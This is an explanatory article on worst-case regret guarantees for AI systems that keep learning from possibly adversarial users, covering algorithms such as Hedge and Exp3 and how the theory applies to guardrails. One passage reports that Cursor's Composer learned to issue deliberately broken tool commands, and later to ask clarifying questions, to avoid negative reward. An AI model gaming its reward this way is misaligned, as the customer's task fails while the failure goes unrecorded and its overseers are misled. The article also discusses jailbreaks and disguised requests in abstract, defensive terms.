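# AI systems that keep learning from adversarial users: what worst-case guarantees exist

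## Systems that learn from their users, and how losses are counted

Most machine-learning systems are trained and then released in a fixed form. Some keep changing after release, partly in response to their users. Computer scientists study such systems under the name "online learning", where "online" means that the system alternates between deciding and learning, one case at a time. Many of the field's theorems hold even if every user is trying to make the system fail. How useful such a theorem is for a chatbot or a coding assistant depends on how the product changes and on what the theorem counts as a failure.

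### How a released system changes

User behaviour affects a released product in three ways: through retraining of the model, through memory kept between sessions, and through updates to a guardrail, a separate model that screens requests to a language model or its answers. In late 2026, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude use all three. OpenAI's ChatGPT uses at least retraining and memory.

Retraining a language model changes its weights, the very large set of numbers that make up the model. The clearest public case is Composer, a model that writes and edits code for customers of the company Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor puts a version of the model in front of users and collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) from their sessions. It turns the users'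 reactions into rewards, which are higher for better outcomes, and uses them to adjust all the weights. Cursor then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has got significantly worse. In a live comparison on Composer 1.5, the model's edits survived in the customer's code 2.28% more often after this training, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. With Tab, the model on which Cursor first tried the method, it took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and gather the data for the next step.

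General chatbots also learn from conversations. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company trains ChatGPT further on what people type into it unless they opt out, and a thumbs up or down can send the whole conversation into training even after an opt-out. Business accounts are excluded by default. Under the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google trains its models on chats while a setting called "Keep activity" is on, and on feedback even when it is off. Human reviewers also grade a subset of chats and suggest better answers, which Google uses to improve later responses. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 confirms that the company trained on user interactions, including input from feedback buttons and chats that users allow it to use.

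A product with memory keeps notes about a user and adds the relevant ones to the model's input in later conversations, so the same model may answer the same question differently even though its weights haven't changed. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's notes can draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail. Much of the updating happens between sessions, when a background process described in OpenAI's *Dreaming* reads across many conversations and revises the notes without anyone asking for it. Claude saves its notes as separate topics during the chat. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, this is the default on individual plans, and the notes carry over into later chats and longer tasks that Claude performs in the cloud. Gemini can also retain facts and preferences from one conversation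 to the next.

One person's notes do not ordinarily affect another person's answers, which limits the damage a hostile user can do through them. But where the notes draw on emails and shared files, the hostile party may be someone other than the account holder, such as the person who wrote an email.

Guardrails, by contrast, usually change because someone has got past them or because they block too much. After researchers at Amazon reported a way around the guardrail on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests. In August the company made the guardrail less restrictive for biology. Staff rewrote its written rules, produced new training data from them and retrained it, which cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about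 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Users' conversations also contribute to guardrail updates. In *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, Anthropic reserves the right to train its Safeguards team's models on chats flagged for safety review, and Google lists "updating safety classifiers and model filters" among its uses of Gemini data.

### The protocol

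The theory reduces all of this to an exchange that repeats, round after round:

1. An input arrives, such as a user's request.
2. The system makes a decision: it answers, refuses, or passes the request to another model.
3. The decision incurs a loss, a number that measures how bad it was, usually between 0 and 1.
4. The system receives some feedback about the loss and updates itself.

The number of rounds is the horizon, T. Retraining, memory and guardrail updates are all ways to carry out step 4. Step 4 rarely happens after every decision. For example, Cursor updates Composer in large batches, and Anthropic's biology update came about two months after launch. The update delay, k, is the number of decisions a system makes before anyone can correct a mistake in an earlier one. A service that retrains after every 2,000 requests may make the same mistake up to 2,000 times before it retrains.

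A second gap between the protocol and the products is that a theorem covers a learner whose update follows a stated formula, while the companies' updates combine automatic adjustment with human judgement. Engineers choose what counts as a reward, and experts comment on a guardrail's rules. The learner is therefore the whole organisation, and a guarantee applies only to the extent that the organisation behaves like the formula.

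As a hypothetical example, a service handles T = 1,000,000 requests, 100 from each of 10,000 users. For each request, it chooses one of 1,000 screening rules to decide whether to let a language model answer. The rules can be thought of as versions of a guardrail, some stricter than others, and the service may switch rules between requests. A wrong decision has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0, so the total loss is the number of wrong decisions.

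A wrong decision can be a false positive, where the service blocks a harmless request, or a false negative, where it lets a harmful one through. Assigning the same loss to both is a simplification, and a bad one for some services. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because it judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic while a false positive was merely frustrating. A designer can reflect that judgement by assigning a loss of 1 to letting a harmful request through and, say, 0.001 to blocking a harmless one. The guarantees still hold with unequal losses, but they scale with the largest loss possible in a single round.

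### Regret and harm

No system can promise a small total loss against arbitrary users, since the requests may be ones that every available rule gets wrong. Theorists therefore measure a learner against a benchmark. They choose a set of rules or strategies, the comparator class, and ask which single member would have done best on the sequence of requests that actually came. In the example the comparator class is the set of 1,000 screening rules. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of that best member:

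Regret = [ℓ₁(a₁) + … + ℓ_T(a_T)] − min over h in H of [ℓ₁(h) + … + ℓ_T(h)]

Here a₁ is the rule the service used in round 1, ℓ₁(h) is the loss rule h incurs in round 1, and H is the comparator class. The service must choose a rule in each round, while the minimum is taken with hindsight. If the best of the 1,000 rules would have made 30,000 mistakes and the service made 34,000, its regret is 4,000, or 0.4 per hundred requests. Regret can be negative, because a service that switches rules at the right moments may incur less loss than any single rule used throughout.

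Regret is sublinear when it grows more slowly than T, so that the average per round tends to zero. A learner with this property is called no-regret, which is misleading because its total regret can keep growing. If regret grew as the square root of T, it would be 1,000 after a million requests and 10,000 after a hundred million, while the average per request would fall from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand.

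Realised harm is the damage that actually occurs, whatever the benchmark would have done and whether or not the recorded loss captures it. In the example above, people bore the consequences of all 34,000 wrong decisions, including the 30,000 that the best rule would also have made.

The recorded loss can also miss the harm entirely. Jackson and colleagues describe an example from Cursor's model Composer, which issues commands to tools, for example to read a file. Cursor at first excluded cases with invalid commands from the training data. Training then favoured deliberately broken commands on tasks where the model was likely to fail, because a broken command never received a negative reward. The customer's task still failed, but no loss was recorded. Cursor fixed this by counting broken commands as bad outcomes. It later found that the model had begun responding with clarifying questions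 instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalised for code it had not written. Neither problem involved an attack on the system. A regret bound computed from those rewards would have been valid but would not have counted the failures.

### What each side knows

How well a system can learn depends on how much it sees at step 4. With full-information feedback it sees the loss of every possible action, including those it did not take. With bandit feedback it sees only the loss of the action it took. (The name comes from the gambler at a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", who learns what one machine pays and nothing about the others.)

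Both occur in practice. The service in the example has full information if an auditor later establishes whether each request was harmful, because it can then run all 1,000 rules on the request and see which would have erred. But if some rules ask the user a follow-up question or send the request to a different model, the rest of the conversation depends on the rule in force, and nobody can reconstruct what another rule would have led to. Composer has the same limitation, because customers react only to the edit they received. Google's reviewers provide something in between by suggesting better answers.

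Theorists call whoever or whatever determines the inputs and losses the adversary, which need not be a person or malicious. An oblivious adversary, such as a script that sends a prepared list of requests regardless of the replies, fixes the whole sequence before the first round. An adaptive adversary chooses each input or loss after seeing what the learner has done so far, like a user who rewords a request once the service has refused it. Theorists usually assume that either kind may know the learner's algorithm in full, but not the outcome of its random choices in the current round. The restriction matters because an adversary that could predict every decision could choose inputs and losses that make each one wrong.

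A worst-case guarantee holds for every sequence the adversary could produce. Any probability in it comes from the learner's own random choices, not from assumptions about the users. An accuracy figure from a test set predicts future errors only if future requests resemble the test set. Suppose a rule errs on 1% of a random sample of last month's requests. If this month's million requests resemble last month's, the service can expect about 10,000 errors. But if one user finds a wording that the rule gets wrong, and all 10,000 users learn it and send it 100 times each, the rule could be wrong on all million requests, even though the 1% estimate was correct for last month.

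The worst-case figure is an upper bound, and a service with mostly well-meaning users may stay far below it. The bound holds only under stated assumptions about how large a loss can be, what the adversary sees and whether the feedback is honest. It doesn't cover a user who does something those assumptions exclude.

### What a hostile user can do

"Adversarial" covers several kinds of conduct, and a guarantee against one may be worthless against another.

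A user who wants the system to make mistakes can send the inputs its rules handle worst, such as questions on the border between medicine and poisoning. This requires no knowledge of the system's past decisions, so an oblivious adversary can do it.

Users can react to a system's past decisions, so its behaviour shapes the requests it receives later. Someone whose request fails tries another wording, and someone whose request succeeds repeats it and tells others. This makes the benchmark less reliable, because a rule that looks poor on the requests the service received might have drawn quite different ones if the service had used it from the start. Guardrail updates create this kind of loop. Anthropic has committed to updating its classifiers as it learns of new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), and users can study each update in turn.

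A user may disguise an input to get an answer rather than to cause an error for its own sake. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors make dangerous biological tasks look like ordinary research, and a student who claims to be a nurse to get a fuller reply does the same thing on a small scale. Disguise takes effort and often makes the answer less useful, so self-interested users limit how much they disguise their inputs. This makes them more predictable than saboteurs, and researchers can use that predictability to prove theorems.

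Finally, a user can report false feedback. This enters at step 4 of the protocol, while hard inputs, reactions and disguises all enter at step 1 and don't distort the measured loss. Someone who marks good answers as bad, or rewards harmful ones, changes the losses the system records, and anyone with an account can use the thumbs buttons on the large chatbots. In the running example, 100 dishonest users are 1% of the total. If each lies about all 100 of their requests, 10,000 of the million reports are false, and the regret computed from the reports can differ from the true regret by thousands of mistakes.

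## Regret bounds when inputs may be arbitrary

A learner can keep its regret small without any assumption about how users choose their requests. The standard algorithm for this is Hedge, also called exponential weights or multiplicative weights. Volodymyr Vovk published a version in 1990, and Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth published another in 1994. Hedge requires a finite set of rules and full-information feedback. The screening service in the running example has both if an auditor checks every request.

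### Hedge

Hedge gives each of the N rules a weight, which starts at 1. In every round it does three things:

1. It picks a rule at random, with probability proportional to the rule's weight, and follows it.
2. It observes the loss ℓ of every rule, including those it did not follow.
3. It multiplies each rule's weight by e^(−ηℓ), where η is a small positive number called the learning rate.

A rule loses a little weight each time it makes a mistake and none when it is right. In the example, the best learning rate is about 0.0074, so each mistake reduces a rule's weight by 0.74%. A rule with 1,000 more mistakes than another is therefore about 1,700 times less likely to be picked.

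Seldin (2025) gives the full proof in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*. It tracks the total weight W of all the rules. Hedge's expected loss in one round is m, the sum of m over all T rounds is M, and the total loss of the best rule is L*.

- In each round, W shrinks to a fraction of its previous value. That fraction is the average of e^(−ηℓ) over the rules, weighted by the probabilities with which Hedge picks them. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for quantities between 0 and 1, puts it at no more than e^(−ηm + η²/8). Since W starts at N, it ends at no more than N·e^(−ηM + η²T/8).
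- W also ends at no less than the weight of the best rule alone, which is e^(−ηL*).
- Putting the two together, taking logarithms and dividing by η gives M − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The left-hand side is the expected regret. On the right, the first term is the price of starting out with no idea which rule is best, and a higher learning rate reduces it. The second is the price of overreacting to single rounds, and a higher learning rate increases it. The two balance at η = √(8 ln N / T), which gives

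Regret ≤ √((T/2) ln N).

With a million requests and 1,000 rules, this bound is about 1,858. If the best rule would have made 30,000 mistakes, Hedge makes at most 31,858 on average, whatever the users send. Seldin's main proof uses a cruder inequality and gives a regret bound twice as large. The step with Hoeffding's lemma appears in *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts* (2012), where the rules are competing forecasts of electricity demand.

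The argument works round by round and makes no assumption about where the losses come from, so it also holds against an adaptive adversary, as long as the adversary cannot predict the current random pick. The figure of 1,858 is an average over those picks. Regret in a single run can exceed it, but with 99% probability by no more than about 1,500.

Some practical complications raise the bound only a little. A service that doesn't know T in advance can lower its learning rate as it goes, and *Online mirror descent and dual averaging* (2020) gives a bound of √(T ln N) for that case, or about 2,628. This is √2 times the original bound. Going from 1,000 rules to a million would raise the original bound by the same factor, because N enters only through its logarithm. Slow updates raise it more. With an update delay of k, each batch of k requests acts as one round with up to k mistakes, and the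 original bound grows by a factor of √k. For k = 2,000 it is about 83,000.

No algorithm can guarantee much lower regret than Hedge. Suppose an adversary flips coins so that in every round each rule errs with probability one half, independently of the others. Any learner then makes about 500,000 mistakes in a million rounds, while the best of 1,000 rules in hindsight makes only about 498,380. The expected regret of every algorithm is therefore about 1,620, compared with Hedge's guarantee of 1,858. The ratio between the two figures tends to 1 as the numbers of rules and rounds grow. Orabona and Pál (2015), in *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Lower Bound on the Minimax Regret of Learning with Expert Advice*, proved a lower bound for finite numbers of rules and rounds that has the same constant in the limit. The coin-flipping adversary is oblivious and needs no knowledge of the algorithm, so keeping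 the algorithm secret would not help.

### When the learner sees only one loss

The service cannot carry out Hedge's second step if it cannot tell what losses the other rules would have incurred. Exp3, an algorithm by Peter Auer and colleagues, uses estimates instead. If the service followed a rule that it had probability p of picking, and incurred loss ℓ, it records a loss of ℓ/p for that rule and 0 for all the others. It then runs Hedge on the recorded numbers. If a rule has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being picked, each of its observed mistakes counts a thousand times, which on average exactly makes up for its unobserved mistakes.

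Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, prove a bound of √(2TN ln N) for Exp3. The number of rules, N, now also appears outside the logarithm because the estimates, though right on average, vary so much that the overreaction term in the proof grows by a factor of N. In the example, the bound is about 117,500 extra mistakes, or nearly 12 per hundred requests. The service would need to handle four billion requests for Exp3's guarantee per request to match Hedge's at one million.

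No algorithm could avoid most of this regret, because it comes from the missing information. With a million requests and 1,000 rules, the service can try each rule about 1,000 times. Suppose one rule errs 47% of the time and all the rest err 50% of the time. Over 1,000 trials, chance moves a rule's error rate by about 1.6 percentage points in either direction, so dozens of the worse rules will look as good as the best one. A service that fails to find the best rule makes about 30,000 more mistakes over the million requests. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi use this argument to prove that any algorithm's worst-case regret must grow at least in proportion to √(TN). A later family of algorithms achieves that rate, removing the logarithm from Exp3's bound.

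Unlike Hedge's guarantee, Exp3's is weaker against adaptive users. The Exp3 bound compares the service with the rule that is best on average over the service's random picks. Against an oblivious adversary, this is the same as ordinary regret. An adaptive adversary's requests depend on the picks, so the best rule may differ from one run to the next, and the bound doesn't limit regret against the best rule in each run. A variant called Exp3.P fixes this by giving every rule a minimum chance of being picked and adding a small bias to the estimates. In the example, it guarantees regret of at most about 440,000, which would still allow the service to be wrong on almost half of all requests.

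The figures can come back down when the rules have few decisions to choose from. If 1,000 rules choose among only four decisions (answer, refuse, ask a question, or pass the request to another model), and the loss depends only on the decision, then trying one rule also reveals the loss of every rule that would have made the same decision. Chase, Ito and Mehalel proved in *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice* (2025) that the best achievable regret with K decisions is of order √(TK log(N/K)). That is roughly 4,700 in the example, up to a constant factor.

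The other option is to get full information on some requests. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that if an auditor can work out every rule's loss on m of the T requests, the best achievable regret is of order T√((ln N)/m). Auditing 1% of the million requests gives a regret of about 26,000, again up to a constant. The service must choose the audited requests at random, because users who could predict the audits would behave well only on audited requests.

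### Infinitely many rules

Many guardrails compute a risk score and block everything above a cutoff. If the score runs from 0 to 1 and the cutoff can be any number in between, there are infinitely many rules, so a bound that contains ln N is useless.

This is no obstacle for a learner that trains on random data. The number of examples it needs depends on the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Cutoffs have a VC dimension of 1, because a cutoff can be set to block or allow any single request, but no cutoff blocks the lower-scoring of two requests and allows the higher-scoring one. With a VC dimension this small, the learner needs few examples.

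Yet an adversary can make every learner fail on the same class. It first sends a request with a score of 0.5. If the service lets it through, the request turns out to be harmful, so the right cutoff must be below 0.5, and the next request scores 0.25. If the service blocks it, the request turns out to be harmless, and the next one scores 0.75. Each request lands in the middle of the range of cutoffs still possible. The service is wrong every time, although at every stage some cutoff would have classified all the requests so far correctly. Randomising its decisions can at best halve the service's errors. If the adversary flips a coin to decide whether each request is harmful, the service errs on average on 500,000 of a million requests, while the best cutoff errs on none.

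The Littlestone dimension measures how many mistakes an adversary can force. It is defined using trees in which each node is an input and its two branches are the two possible labels. The dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree in which every path from top to bottom agrees with some rule in the class. An adversary can force one mistake per level by moving down this tree and always choosing the label that the learner did not predict. If some rule in the class is always right, a suitable learner never makes more mistakes than the dimension. For 1,000 rules the dimension is at most 9, because a tree of depth 10 has 1,024 paths and each path needs a different rule. The dimension is infinite for rules that set a cutoff on a continuous line.

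In *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification*, Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues (2021) showed that when no rule in a class is perfect, the optimal regret over T rounds is √(dT) up to constant factors, where d is the class's Littlestone dimension. This settled a question open since 2009. They also proved a result relevant to auditing a service from a random sample of its requests. Even if an adversary sees which requests are kept and chooses later ones accordingly, a large enough sample still gives a good estimate of every rule's error rate when the Littlestone dimension is finite, though this can fail when it is infinite.

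The adversary can force mistakes about a cutoff without limit only if the cutoff has infinite precision and the adversary can choose each input exactly. If a computer stores the cutoff in 32 bits, there are about four billion possible values, and the adversary can force at most 32 mistakes before the right one is known. Researchers have also studied adversaries that can't choose inputs exactly.

In smoothed analysis, the adversary chooses a probability distribution for each input, and the input is drawn at random from it. The distribution must be σ-smooth, which limits how concentrated it can be: no region can be more than 1/σ times as likely as under some fixed reference distribution. With a uniform reference and σ = 0.01, the adversary must spread each request over at least 1% of the range of scores. After seven halvings, the range of possible cutoffs is narrower than that, so some of the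 adversary's requests start to miss it, and most miss it as it narrows further.

*Online Learning* (Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari, 2011) introduced a model of this kind and gave cutoffs as the example of a class that it might make learnable. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021) proved that the regret is nearly the same as for learning from random data, even when the adversary adapts its distributions to everything that has happened. The VC dimension again determines what a learner can achieve. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (2025) states the bound as √(T · VC · log(T/σ)), which is about 4,300 for the cutoffs, up to a constant factor.

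According to *Efficient and Near-Optimal Smoothed Online Learning for Generalized Linear Functions* (2022), the first algorithms with such bounds were too slow for practical use. Later algorithms, including those in *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (2022), rely on a subroutine that finds the best rule for a given set of data, which is roughly the goal of ordinary training.

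Since σ appears only inside a logarithm, even a little randomness in the inputs improves the bound a lot, but the inputs must contain some. For a risk score, measurement noise or natural variation in phrasing might provide it, whereas a user who pastes a known jailbreak word for word adds almost none.

### Large models

None of this transfers directly to retraining a language model. In principle, one could treat every possible setting of the weights as a rule. A small model with a billion 16-bit weights has 2 to the power of 16 billion settings, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 11 billion. Hedge's bound would then exceed the total number of requests until the service had handled about 5.5 billion of them. Hedge would also have to evaluate every setting on every request, which is infeasible.

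Companies instead train with variants of gradient descent, which nudges all the weights in the direction that most reduces the latest loss. Hazan's textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) is a standard reference for its regret bound. If D is the distance from the starting weights to the best fixed weights, and G is the steepest slope of any loss, the regret is at most DG√T. The number of weights does not appear in the bound. The proof tracks the learner's distance to the best weights. Whenever the learner does worse than those weights would have, its step brings it closer to them, and this limits the regret because the starting distance is finite.

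That argument requires the loss to be convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. A convex loss has no separate valleys, so the downhill direction always points at least partly towards the best weights. Some guardrails have a convex loss, for example a linear classifier applied to the internal activations of a frozen model. The language model's own loss has many valleys, so a step that improves the latest answer may lead away from better weights. The bound therefore does not cover updates like Cursor's retraining of Composer.

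One way around this is to apply the theory to a choice among finished models. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Learning Live?*, study a system that chooses before each task from a list of prepared configurations. Each configuration pairs a prompt with a set of weights. If the system learns how every configuration would have done, and tasks don't affect each other, this is exactly Hedge's setting, and the bound of √((T/2) ln N) applies however large the models are. (When earlier choices leave behind files or conversation history that affect later tasks, the comparison needs policy regret, which a later section covers.)

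Kim and colleagues also show that low regret does not guarantee good performance. They tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on Spider, a benchmark in which a model turns questions into database queries. A selector that could change only the prompt had six configurations to choose from, and one that could change both prompt and weights had 24. The prompt-only selector had lower regret relative to its own list, partly because a short list is easier to search, but it failed on more questions because the best configurations were not on its list. The theory takes the list as given, so it does not guarantee that whoever writes the prompts or trains the weights will produce good configurations.

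A second approach is to keep the weights fixed and see whether the model can learn within its context window, the text it can take into account at once. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (Mohri, Sanford and colleagues, 2026) considers a decision-maker who uses a model to predict an opponent's next move and then responds to the prediction. If the opponent's moves come from the distribution on which the model was trained, and the model has learned it perfectly, the best response has an expected regret of zero or less. But a hostile opponent can work out what the best response will be, so always playing it can fail badly. Adding some randomness to the response fixes that problem, but regret also depends on the predictions. If the model always gives the next bit a one-in-three chance of being 1, the decision-maker bets on 0, and an opponent who always plays 1 wins nearly every time.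 If the model instead predicts each move according to how often it has occurred so far, the decision-maker behaves almost exactly like Hedge.

Mohri and colleagues then show that any model with an unbounded context window can be made safe in this sense without changing much about it. The modified model tracks the regret its predictions have caused. It predicts as before until that regret exceeds what Hedge would have had by a set margin, then switches to predicting by past frequency. Ordinary sequences almost never trigger the switch. For two possible actions and 1,000 rounds, one choice of the margin changes the model's distribution over sequences by at most two parts in a million.

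A model with a bounded window may be unable to achieve low regret while staying close to its original distribution. Two sources can disagree about almost every next token but look identical through any window of a given length. A model that sees only the window can't tell which source it faces, so it must either give up accuracy on one or accept high regret on the other. Mohri and colleagues construct a model with a window of half the horizon for which every modification with the same window either changes the distribution by more than 1/24 or has a regret of more than 1/24 per round against some opponent. Lengthening the window can reduce the regret per round to roughly one over the square root of the extra length, ignoring logarithms. That rate is fixed for a given window, so the total regret can still grow in proportion to T.

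They also trained a three-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with a window of 1,024 bits. The modified version had vanishing regret on all eight kinds of test sequence and kept its advantage on the kind it was trained for. All eight were random sequences with fixed or drifting frequencies, so none reacted to the model. The theory assumes that the opponent's move is visible after every round and, in its main version, that the payoffs are known. Open-ended conversations don't meet these assumptions, though screening decisions might.

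Measurements suggest that larger models do not behave like Hedge by default. In *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers*, Anand, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3, first released in late 2024, over 100 rounds. In each round, the model received the predictions of four "experts", made its own prediction, and then received the right answer. In half of the runs, it also wrote itself a note after each round. The table gives its average regret over 30 runs per condition when the task was described in abstract terms.

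| Experts | With notes | Without notes |
|---|---|---|
| One clearly best | 7.6 | 13.9 |
| All similar | 6.0 | 8.2 |
| One almost always wrong | 5.0 | 17.5 |

With four experts and 100 rounds, Hedge guarantees regret of at most 8.3 against any sequence. Without notes, DeepSeek-V3 did much worse than that in two of the three conditions, even though the experts' errors were random. It seemed to rely on the last few rounds. Its notes often included running tallies of each expert's correct predictions, which is essentially the information in Hedge's weights. When the same task was presented as weather forecasting, notes helped in two conditions and made no real difference in the third. The model ran without step-by-step reasoning, so newer models may well do better. But even a low average regret over random experts would not be a worst-case guarantee.

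Anand and colleagues also proved that the transformer architecture does not rule out low regret. They constructed a two-layer transformer that reproduces the weighted majority algorithm, a close relative of Hedge, by storing the logarithms of all the algorithm's weights in one vector that it carries from round to round.

All these results concern choosing from a short list or predicting one symbol. A chatbot has to produce new text, and it may not find out whether the text was acceptable. *No-Regret Language Generation* (Li, Raman and Tewari, 2026) models this as a game in which a "language" is any infinite set of valid strings. In each round, the generator outputs a string it has not yet been shown, and the adversary then reveals a new valid example. The generator never learns whether its own output was valid.

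For some classes of languages, no generator can guarantee even one correct output. One example is the class of all languages that omit only finitely many strings. After T rounds, the omitted strings may be exactly the ones the generator produced, in which case it was wrong every time. But if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension d, some generator makes at most on the order of d·log(1 + T/d) mistakes. A learner that predicts labels and sees the correct answers would make at most d mistakes, so the lack of feedback adds only a logarithmic factor. A finite VC dimension is not enough to guarantee such a bound.

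Li and colleagues extend this to examples that no single language in the class fits, as when some of the users' examples are invalid. Here, regret measures how many more invalid strings the generator produces than it was shown, and it is of order √(dT log(1 + T/d)). If 5% of the examples are invalid, a generator with zero regret may still produce invalid text 5% of the time.

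## The benchmark in a regret bound and the harm it leaves out

The service in the running example could have almost no regret and still do a great deal of damage. A regret bound limits only one part of realised harm, which is the sum of three terms:

Realised harm = the benchmark's own loss + regret + the harm that the recorded loss misses

The first two terms add up to the loss that the service records. The third is the harm people suffer minus that recorded loss, so it is negative if the record overstates the harm. Hedge's bound of 1,858 applies only to the second term. If the best of the 1,000 rules errs on 2% of the million requests, the bound still allows 21,858 wrong decisions on average, and the benchmark accounts for more than nine-tenths of that total.

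### High harm with low regret

A service can have no regret and still err on 40% of requests if the best rule on its list also errs on 40%. Users who know the rules can cause this by looking for requests that every rule gets wrong. A longer list helps if it contains a better rule, and going from 1,000 rules to a million raises the regret bound by only about 770 mistakes.

The loss may also measure the wrong thing. Suppose users disguise 5,000 harmful requests so well that the auditor marks them as harmless. If the service lets them all through, none are recorded as mistakes, so the number of actual mistakes the bound permits rises from 21,858 to 26,858. Hedge also lowers the weight of rules that correctly block disguised requests, because each block is recorded as a false positive. A total also treats all mistakes as interchangeable, which is wrong when some cannot be undone.

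Finally, the errors may fall on a few people. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 users write in a language that the best rule handles badly. The rule is wrong on all 20,000 of their requests, which make up 2% of the total, and right on everything else. A service that always followed this rule would have zero regret and an error rate of 2%, even if another rule on the list was right on all 20,000. Sun, Chzhen and colleagues (2026), in *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning*, start from the problem that good overall accuracy can hide bad results for a subpopulation.

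### Richer benchmarks

Theorists deal with uneven errors by comparing the learner with a more demanding benchmark than one fixed rule. Enlarging the comparator class never raises the loss of its best member and may lower it. But the learner must then distinguish more candidates using the same data, so the bound on its regret rises. The table shows this for the running example. The last two bounds hold only up to a constant factor.

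| Benchmark | Bound on regret | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed rule | √((T/2) ln N) | 1,858 |
| A sequence of rules with up to s switches | √((T/2)(s+1)(ln N + ln(eT/(s+1)))) | 10,310 for 10 switches |
| The best rule on every stretch of up to τ requests | √((τ/2) ln(eNτ)) | 293 per stretch of 10,000 |
| The best rule for each of G groups, where group g sends T_g requests | √(T_g ln(N(G+1))) | 470 for a group with 20,000 requests, if there are 50 groups |
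| The best systematic replacement of the learner's own choices (swap regret) | √(TN ln N) | 83,000 |

**Switching.** Suppose that, over a million requests, one rule is right on the first half and wrong on the second, another rule does the reverse, and all the others are always wrong. Hedge soon settles on the first rule and follows it through almost all of the second half, because the other rule starts that half with 500,000 more mistakes. Hedge errs on about half of all requests. The best fixed rule does too, so the regret bound holds, even though a benchmark allowed to switch rules once would have made no mistakes.

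An algorithm called Fixed Share avoids this by taking a small fraction of the total weight after each Hedge update and spreading it equally over all the rules, so that no rule falls too far behind to recover. *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2012) proves the bound in the table. With the settings for ten switches, the algorithm redistributes about 0.001% of the weight in each round. A rule that has been useless so far can then take over after making about 450 fewer mistakes than the rule that currently has the most weight.

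This guarantee allows 8,452 more mistakes of regret than Hedge's, so it is better only if ten switches reduce the benchmark's mistakes by more than 8,452. With 1,000 switches, the bound rises to about 86,000. A benchmark that could switch on every request would make no mistakes as long as some rule was right each time. But an adversary that flips coins makes any learner err on half of its requests, so sublinear regret against that benchmark is impossible.

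**Every interval.** A bound on total regret doesn't limit how many of the extra mistakes fall on the same day. A bound on interval regret does, because it compares the learner on each stretch of requests with the rule that was best on that stretch. Fixed Share achieves the figure of 293 for stretches of 10,000 requests if the service chooses that length in advance. A single ceiling for stretches of all lengths would be too loose for short ones, as *Online Learning* points out. It would have to be of order √T, here 1,000 mistakes, and a stretch of 1,000 requests can't have more than that anyway.

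*Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Daniely, Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz, 2015) removed the need to choose a length. Its algorithm runs copies of a learner such as Hedge on intervals whose lengths are powers of two, and gives more weight to the copies that have done well. By the millionth request, about 20 copies are running. The algorithm's regret on every stretch grows as the square root of the stretch's length, times a logarithmic factor. However, the constants are so large that with 1,000 rules, the stated bound exceeds the number of requests on any stretch shorter than several hundred thousand.

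Low regret on every interval also gives low regret against a comparator sequence with few switches, because the total is the sum of the regret on the intervals between switches. According to *Online Learning with Gradient-Variation Interval Regret* (2026), it is still unclear in general how interval regret relates to dynamic regret, where the comparator may change in every round.

Daniely and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have a guarantee of this kind with bandit feedback, where the learner observes only its own losses. A rule that has been bad for months may be the best one for an afternoon, and the learner can detect this only by trying the rule that afternoon. Constantly trying every rule would add too much loss.

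**User groups.** Regret on a group is the service's loss on that group's requests minus the loss of the rule that would have been best for those requests. If no user belonged to two groups, the service could run one copy of Hedge per group. *Group-wise oracle-efficient algorithms for online multi-group learning* (2024) explains that this fails when groups overlap. The copies may then give different answers to the same request. Running one copy for every combination of groups would avoid this, but 50 groups have about a quadrillion possible combinations, and most copies would receive too few requests to learn anything.

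*Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts* (Blum and Lykouris, 2019) uses a variant of Hedge in which a rule can be inactive in some rounds. The algorithm makes a copy of every rule for each group, active only when a member of that group sends a request, and one more copy that is always active. It chooses among the active copies and has low regret against each copy over the rounds when that copy is active. For the 200 users in the example, this would replace 20,000 mistakes with some multiple of 470. Adding groups raises the regret bound only slightly, because the bound depends on the logarithm of their number. Sun and colleagues prove that, for learning from random data, this dependence cannot be improved in general. The service has to list the groups, and any group missing from the list gets no guarantee.

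As with ordinary regret, guarantees for infinite classes of rules and groups require a weaker adversary. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (2026) covers the case where inputs are independent random draws and only the labels may be adversarial. Its bound is about √(Td), where d measures the complexity of the rules and groups.

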